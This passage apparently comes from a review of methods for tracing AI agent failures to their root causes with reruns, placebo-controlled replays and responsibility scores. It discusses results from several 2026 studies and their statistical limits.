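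In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) used reruns to look for the root causes of failures by an agent that answered questions about proteins. The agent failed 141 of 346 questions. For each failure, one model extracted the agent's claims, compared them with scientific papers and web pages, and kept those that several sources refuted. Another model chose some of these false claims and corrected them, changing as little else as possible. The original agent then resumed from the edited step. If its new answer was right, the chosen claims counted as the root cause. Otherwise, the software tried other claims until the agent answered correctly or no attempts remained.

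The reruns repaired 65 of the 141 failures, or 46.1%. In the most common type of failure, the agent found the right evidence but didn't connect it to the answer, and the reruns repaired 33 of these 68 cases. They repaired 13 of the 36 cases in which the agent had a fact wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest that false facts are harder to repair because later steps build on them. They may be right, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

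A repaired run doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct, because the agent might have succeeded without the repair. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. Feng and colleagues kept everything before the edited step fixed, which removes earlier variation, but the later steps could still come out differently, and their rule depends only on whether the answer became right.

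Canale and Soulis cite an experiment in which rerunning failed systems without any diagnosis repaired 6.90% of failures. If the protein agent recovered at that rate, one rerun each would repair about 10 of its 141 failures. Five reruns each could repair as many as 42, since 1 − 0.931⁵ is about 30%. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain all 65 repairs, but the share due to luck depends on how many attempts each failure received.

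Canale and Soulis address this by adding a placebo. They restore the run to the moment before the suspected step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and once with the old one, the repair scores 60 percentage points.

The agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated back office for an online shop. Many of their failures went away by themselves. The researchers retried 124 failures twice from the start, and 46 did not recur either time. They then restarted the other 78 partway through with the original action, and kept the 62 in which the agent recovered at most one time in five.

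On these 62 persistent failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. A model gets full credit for any single action that rescues the run, even if the original mistake was made 20 steps earlier, so the score is not an exact measure of how well models assign blame.

Failed repairs are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues' method left 76 failures unrepaired. The software may have missed the false claim that mattered, or corrected it badly. The agent may have repeated the mistake later, or a second error may have been enough to spoil the answer. The question may also have been too hard. An unrepaired failure therefore doesn't rule out the edited step as the cause, or show that no step was to blame. The same doubts apply to the five failures in Canale and Soulis that none of the 13 models could repair.

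Reruns also depend on restoring the original situation exactly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how closely an unaltered replay matches the original run, and finds that earlier replay methods don't report this. Canale and Soulis do check that every earlier observation comes back identical, which is possible because their shop is simulated. A live website or a plant's sensor database may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The model can also behave differently when rerun. Du and Chen found that processing several requests at once changes the rounding in a model's calculations, so they run exact replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

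Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step in a team of agents also changes the later prompts, tool results and handoffs, so different reruns may point to different culprits. Repeating each rerun several times helps, because a single pair of continuations can't establish what one action contributed (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026). But every repetition costs money, and an action that has already damaged a machine can't be rerun.

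### Scoring shared responsibility

In most of these tests, a method must identify a single responsible agent. Du and Chen instead add up the differences between the degree of responsibility a method assigns to each agent and that agent's true degree. If two agents each have a true degree of ½ and a method assigns no responsibility to any agent, its error is 1.

They compared several methods on the 145 failures from their experiment with school maths problems.

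| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| LLM judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Testing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's error is less than a third of the judge's, but the test favours Audita. Du and Chen calculated the true degrees from the same definitions of duty and causation that Audita uses, and nearly all of these failures had joint causes. A judge that names one agent can't score well on such cases, even if it finds the original mistake every time. Audita's error is closer to that of the Shapley value, which had the lower error on the smallest model they tried (0.041 against 0.111).

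They generated 300 accidents in a simulated factory in which no agent was at fault, and asked LLM judges who was responsible. The judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer. An engineer who asks a model which agent caused a failure should therefore first establish, from the tool results and the agents' registered duties, that an agent did something wrong.
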